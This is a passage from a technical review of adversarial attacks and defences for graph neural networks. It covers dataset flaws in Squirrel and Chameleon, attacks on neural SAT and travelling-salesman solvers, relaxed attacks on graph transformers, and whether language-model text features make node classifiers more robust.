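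The two results concern different questions. Ngo and colleagues deliberately assumed that attackers and defenders know nothing of each other's methods, so they left out attacks built to get around a particular defence. An attack planned on a plain GCN isn't designed to avoid linking dissimilar nodes, so GNNGuard filters out many of the edges it adds. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that pass it.

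They did test a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, on two other defences (ElasticGNN and RobustGCN), and found only marginal differences. This is weak reassurance, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had to do much more than attack the defended model directly. For example, they replaced parts of the defences that gave unusable gradients and adjusted the attack's loss. Zheng and colleagues, whose benchmark also hides the defence from the attacker, concede that a defence can't be expected to stay completely secret. GNNGuard's low rates therefore measure its protection against attackers who don't know it is being used.

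The benchmark's main text also needs correcting where it describes poisoning as generally easier to defend against than evasion. In the appendix averages for one edge on Cora, all nine defences misclassified slightly more targets under poisoning than under evasion.

### The heterophilous graphs

Nettack did well on the homophilous graphs but poorly on Squirrel and Chameleon. The main text reports a mean rank of 5.48 on these two graphs, second from last, but in the detailed tables for undefended models Nettack is last in nearly every test, with a mean rank close to 7. Its success rate against the GCN on Squirrel was about 2% with either one edge or five. FGA was the strongest attack overall on the two graphs.

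These graphs were not hard to attack. Averaged over all seven attacks, changing one edge misled the undefended models on 34.0% of the targets, compared with 27.8% on the homophilous graphs. Extra edges added less than they did on the homophilous graphs, and with five edges the rate was 46.9%, compared with 52.2% on the homophilous graphs.

Nettack must therefore have failed because of how it picks edges, and GOttack, which uses the same kind of score, also did poorly. Degree may play a part, since Squirrel averages over 80 links per node and Nettack tends to pick partners with few links. According to the theory of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, such partners are not always the harmful ones in a graph like this. But FGA and PGD also plan their attacks on a GCN and did well, so this is at best part of the explanation.

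GNNGuard's results on these graphs are hardly usable. Neighbours in Chameleon are rarely similar, so GNNGuard removed every edge, and its misclassification rate was therefore exactly zero for every attack and budget. On Squirrel, four attacks all had a success rate of 35.73%, whether they changed one edge or five, so the figure probably reflects something other than the attacks.

Duplicate nodes are a more basic fault in the datasets. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, found 1,387 duplicates among Chameleon's 2,277 nodes and 2,978 among Squirrel's 5,201. Each duplicate has the same outgoing links as another node and exactly the same average monthly traffic, which determines its class. Copies of the same page are in both the training and test sets, so a model can classify a test page by matching its links to those of a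 training page. GraphSAGE classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46% of the other nodes.

Removing the duplicates lowered a GCN's accuracy on Chameleon from 50.2% to 40.9% and changed the ranking of models. FSGNN had been the best on both Chameleon and Squirrel, but fell to fourth on Chameleon and tenth on Squirrel. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) still uses the original versions for its main results, as is standard, and reports results on the filtered versions separately. On the filtered versions, a GCN reaches only about 35% accuracy on either graph, with five classes.

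The node counts in the 2026 benchmark match the unfiltered graphs. If a model classifies a page by matching its exact set of links, changing one link could break the match, which may partly explain why a single edge did so much damage. The measured effect of heterophily could then partly be an effect of duplication. Running the same attacks on the filtered graphs, or on the new heterophilous datasets that Platonov and colleagues released in 2023, would separate the two effects.

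## The same methods on other discrete models and data

After an attack on a citation network, nobody can be certain that a paper's topic still fits its links. For some other problems that GNNs solve, the correct answer follows logically from the input, so an attacker can change the input and still know the correct answer. Researchers have also applied structure attacks to graph transformers and to graphs whose nodes contain text.

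### Puzzles with a known answer

In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Geisler, Sommer and colleagues attacked neural networks that solve logic and routing problems. They cited Nettack as earlier work on graphs and adapted the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues.

Their main target was NeuroSAT, a GNN for the satisfiability problem (SAT). SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one true entry. An entry, or *literal*, is a variable or its negation. For example,

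(a or b or not c) and (a or c)

is satisfiable, because a = true, b = false, c = true makes both clauses true. NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause, and an edge wherever a clause contains a literal. Adding a literal to a clause therefore adds an edge.

An attacker who knows one solution can add or remove literals without making the formula unsatisfiable, as long as every clause keeps a literal that this solution makes true. In the example, the attacker may delete b or "not c" from the first clause, but not a, which is the only true literal there. The rule is stricter than necessary, since deleting a would leave (b or not c) and (a or c), which is still satisfiable with b = true.

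If a formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, since each deletion only removes a way to make a clause true. The attacker may also add clauses, because the original contradiction remains.

In one published example, NeuroSAT gave a formula with four variables a 100% probability of being satisfiable. The attack shortened several clauses, for instance from (not x₂ or x₁ or x₄) to (not x₂ or x₄), and the probability fell to 0.59%. Setting x₁ to true and the other three variables to false satisfies the formula before and after the attack.

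The attack could change at most 5% of a formula's literals. A single gradient step lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to 26%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 74%. The full search brought accuracy below 50% by changing 0.2% of the literals. Two conventional solvers still solved the altered satisfiable formulas quickly. Glucose took about as long as before, and MiniSAT took 0.14 milliseconds instead of 0.10, so the attack had evidently found weaknesses in NeuroSAT and not just harder problems.

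Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals fooled NeuroSAT in about 30% of cases. NeuroSAT's developers suspected that it predicts "satisfiable" only once it has found a solution. That would explain the difference, because an unsatisfiable formula has no solution.

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Here the attacker adds points. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the best route, and write w for the distance between two points. Inserting a new point Z between them lengthens the route by

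w(P, Z) + w(Q, Z) − w(P, Q).

If this detour is shorter than the detour between any other pair of points, the old route with Z inserted is the best new route. This is because removing Z from any new route leaves a route through the old points, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum. Every new route is therefore at least as long as the old optimum plus the smallest detour.

The shortest route through the corners of a square with sides of 10 has length 40. If an attacker adds a point one unit inside the middle of the bottom side, the detour through it adds 0.20 to the trip between the two bottom corners and at least 1.25 to the trip between any other pair. The shortest route already joins the two bottom corners, so the attacker knows the new one has length 40.20 without solving the problem again.

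Geisler, Sommer and colleagues added five such points to problems with 20 to 40 points. When a route of the requested length existed, the attack usually made a GNN predict that there was none. A second network, which outputs the route itself, was less fragile. After the attack, its routes were a little over 2% longer than the shortest possible ones.

Extra training on attacked formulas raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack only slightly, from 50.0% to 54.0% over both kinds of formula, and its accuracy on unaltered formulas from 89.1% to 89.6%. In principle, accuracy and robustness cannot conflict here, since a perfect solver would also be perfectly robust. But SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, so a fast network will probably always misclassify some formulas that an attacker could find.

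### Restoring the gradients of graph transformers

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. In a *graph transformer*, every node can use information from every other node, weighted by a mechanism called attention. Attention alone does not use the edges, so designers add *positional encodings*, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, or limit part of the attention to neighbours.

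These additions hinder attacks such as PGD and PR-BCD, which rely on measuring how the loss responds to a fraction of an edge. Graphormer, for example, learns a separate vector for each whole-number degree and a separate attention adjustment for each whole-number distance between two nodes, so it has no vector for a node of degree 3.4.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, wrote a relaxed version of five such models. Each relaxed version gives the same output as the original on an ordinary graph, changes continuously between graphs, and costs little more to run. They handled the main obstacles as follows:

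- **Degrees.** A node of degree 3.4 gets 0.6 times the vector for degree 3 plus 0.4 times the vector for degree 4.
- **Distances.** An edge of weight p gets length 1/p, so an unlikely edge is a long detour. The model then interpolates between the two nearest whole distances.
- **Attention to neighbours.** If s_ij is the attention score of neighbour j for node i, and p_ij the weight of the edge, the attention becomes p_ij · exp(s_ij) / Σ_k p_ik · exp(s_ik). A missing edge contributes nothing and a full edge contributes as usual.
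- **Eigenvectors.** Some models describe positions by eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from its edges. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and its gradient is unstable when two eigenvalues are close. Foth and colleagues used a standard first-order estimate of how eigenvalues and eigenvectors shift when the matrix changes.

Relaxed distances may not change when a new edge has a low weight. If two nodes are three links apart, a new edge of weight 0.25 between them has length 4, so the old path is still shorter and their distance stays the same. The new edge shortens the distance only when its weight exceeds one third. Until then, the attack has to rely on other signals, such as the change in degrees.

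GRIT, whose encodings come from random walks, needed no adaptation beyond fractional edges, so it is the easiest of the five to attack with existing tools.

Foth and colleagues then used PR-BCD to run evasion attacks on the relaxed models, with full knowledge of the weights, on 50 test graphs per dataset. Two of the datasets contain news articles, each with a tree of the users who retweeted it, and the model has to detect fake news. The attacker attached real users from other trees without changing their features. Adding links equal to 2% of a tree's edges could halve a model's accuracy. These are real errors, because who shares an article doesn't affect whether it is true.

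An ordinary GCN was considerably more robust on this task than some of the transformers. On CLUSTER, a dataset of artificial graphs, the transformers withstood attacks with small budgets better than two versions of GAT. Each CLUSTER graph has six groups of nodes with only one labeled node per group, and most of the attack's changes involved those six labeled nodes. Foth and colleagues draw no general conclusion about which architecture is more robust.

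One of the five, the Spectral Attention Network (SAN), was surprisingly robust on the fake-news data. But SAN depends on eigenvectors, which are the hardest part to relax, and on a dataset of Reddit discussions, changes planned against a GCN damaged SAN more than the attack designed for it. SAN may therefore have seemed robust partly because the attack was weak.

The relaxations also made adversarial training possible. Graphormer was among the least robust models after normal training, but after adversarial training it was far more robust than a GCN trained the same way. This fits the earlier results for GPR-GNN, which can also learn how much to use the graph's links. The computation needed for attention usually grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the evidence comes from small graphs, averaging about 24 to 131 nodes.

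Later attacks on language models use relaxed gradients too, letting each position in a prompt hold a mixture of possible words during the search.

### Do language-model features make a classifier more robust?

In many graphs, the nodes have text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. Older benchmarks reduce this text to word counts. A language model can turn it into more informative features, which might help a GNN classify a node correctly even when its links are false.

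In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first ran Metattack on Cora and PubMed, changing 20% of the edges. Accuracy fell by 23.1% on average for six models that use language-model features and by 35.5% for an ordinary GCN. The features helped, but the models that used them remained very vulnerable.

In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) ran a larger test. They combined eight sources of features with three GNNs to make 24 models, and tested them against six structure attacks and three text attacks. One of their four graphs, Tape-arxiv23, contains only papers from 2023 or later, so older language models cannot have seen them in training. The table shows a GCN's accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, with the relative drop from its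 clean accuracy in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Source of features | Cora | PubMed | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based baseline | 74.6 (7.9) | 74.1 (14.0) | 51.0 (11.6) |
| TAPE (explanations by GPT-3.5) | 78.0 (4.6) | 84.9 (8.8) | 71.3 (4.2) |
| E5-Large | 80.6 (4.5) | 84.7 (9.0) | 70.0 (4.2) |
| KEA (key terms from GPT-3.5) | 77.0 (8.5) | 77.7 (12.6) | 62.1 (9.8) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4 (5.2) | 73.1 (16.9) | 64.8 (9.4) |

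Ma and colleagues conclude that language-model features make GNNs significantly more robust. That holds for TAPE and E5-Large, but much of the gain in accuracy under attack also appears without an attack. On Tape-arxiv23, the best features raised a GCN's clean accuracy by up to 29%. The relative drop in accuracy is a fairer measure, and by that measure KEA did slightly worse than the word-based baseline on Cora, and LLaMA-2 did worse on PubMed.

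The attack in these tests also seems to have been weak. It reduced the baseline GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 8%, whereas Metattack, with the same 20% budget, reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora by more than 60% in tests by Zhu, Jin and colleagues. The 2026 figures are therefore a poor guide to what a strong attacker could do.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the gains arose because the language models had already seen the test data. They fine-tuned E5-Large with growing shares of test data in its training set. Accuracy rose, but the relative drop under attack stayed about the same, so prior exposure to the test data probably does not explain the robustness.

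### Attacks on the links and the text together

With better features, an attacker can harm a model through its text as well as its graph structure. The text attacks alone did less harm than the structure attacks. But when Ma and colleagues added MAYA, an attack that rewrites sentences, to Metattack on PubMed, the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large features fell from 84.7% to 77.1%. The same GCN with word-based features lost less than one percentage point.

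*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) introduces BadGraph, which also changes both links and text, and its results on Cora show a similar pattern. With word-based features, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 54.7%. With features from a sentence encoder, it fell from 86.0% to 39.9%. Changing only the text lowered accuracy with the sentence encoder to 64.3%, and changing only the links lowered it to 70.2%. A classifier that is robust to false links because it relies on the text may therefore be vulnerable to changes in the text instead.

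Some systems use a language model to classify the nodes and include information about the graph in its input. *TrustGLM* (2025) tested several of these against Nettack, PR-BCD and attacks on the text. One of them, GraphPrompter, lost only 0.98% of its accuracy to a global PR-BCD attack on a product network. Models that relied more on text tended to be more vulnerable to changes in the text, but 24% of text attacks on Cora still succeeded against GraphTranslator, which makes more use of the graph.

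### Asking a language model which links to trust

Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a defence, LLM4RGNN, which repairs the graph before a GNN trains on it. Asking GPT-4 about every pair of papers in PubMed would have cost about $9.7 million, so they trained a smaller model to imitate it:

1. Attack a clean citation graph with Metattack, Nettack and the min-max attack, and collect the edges that they add or remove, along with some untouched ones.
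2. Give GPT-4 the texts at both ends of each edge. Ask for a short analysis and a relevance score from 1 to 6.
3. Discard the answers that contradict what the attacks did, and fine-tune Mistral-7B on the rest.
4. Let Mistral-7B score every edge of a new, possibly poisoned graph, and delete the edges with low scores.
5. Train a small network on these scores to find missing edges between related texts, and add the most likely ones.

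When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, the defence raised a GCN's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv data from 34.0% to 69.2%. STABLE, an older defence, reached 58.2%. On Cora, its lead over STABLE was much smaller, 81.4% to 78.7%.

The repaired ogbn-arxiv graph gave slightly better results after the attack than before it (68.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the malicious edges serve as useful negative examples for the network that adds edges. The repaired graph may instead depend mainly on the texts, so that damage to the original links hardly matters. *Bridging Large Language Models and Graph Structure Learning Models* (2024) offers some support for this, because its method, LangGSL, did better on PubMed when given no links than when given the real ones. LangGSL also outperformed LLM4RGNN on attacked graphs.

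Zhang and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker had access to the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and added only edges that the model scored 4 or higher. With 10% of PubMed's edges changed, the defended GCN was 84.8% accurate. The undefended GCN still reached 81.5%, compared with 67.5% after an ordinary Metattack of the same size. Links between papers that look related are evidently much less harmful, so the filter restricts the attacker. However, the attack was designed to evade only the filter, not the network that adds edges, and it didn't change the texts. BadGraph's results suggest that changing the texts could matter more.

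A more recent method, RTA, retrieves relevant context for each node from beyond its neighbourhood instead of repairing the graph. In *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026), RTA had the highest accuracy under the SGA attack on all four graphs tested, including 84.5% on a network of computer products. The comparison omits accuracies without the attack, so it does not show how much of RTA's lead comes from robustness and how much from better classification in general.

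### What carried over and what did not

Relaxation has been applied most widely, because it needs only a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, and Foth and colleagues showed how to build a smooth substitute when the original model isn't smooth. Metattack's method of computing gradients through training has been applied less widely. Graph transformers, for example, mostly classify graphs that were absent from training, so changing the test graph is a more natural attack than changing the training data.

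Attacks on SAT problems calculate the budget the same way as attacks on citation networks, but the budget has a different meaning. On a citation network, it is meant to keep the correct answer from changing. In SAT, the rules for altering a problem already guarantee this, and every altered problem is valid however much it has changed, so the budget measures only how far the attacker has moved from the original. None of the text-graph studies described here has a comparable guarantee for changes to links.

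Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. Foth and colleagues responded to this criticism by designing attacks for each transformer they tested. The larger study of language-model features did not use adaptive attacks, since its attacker knows nothing about the victim model.
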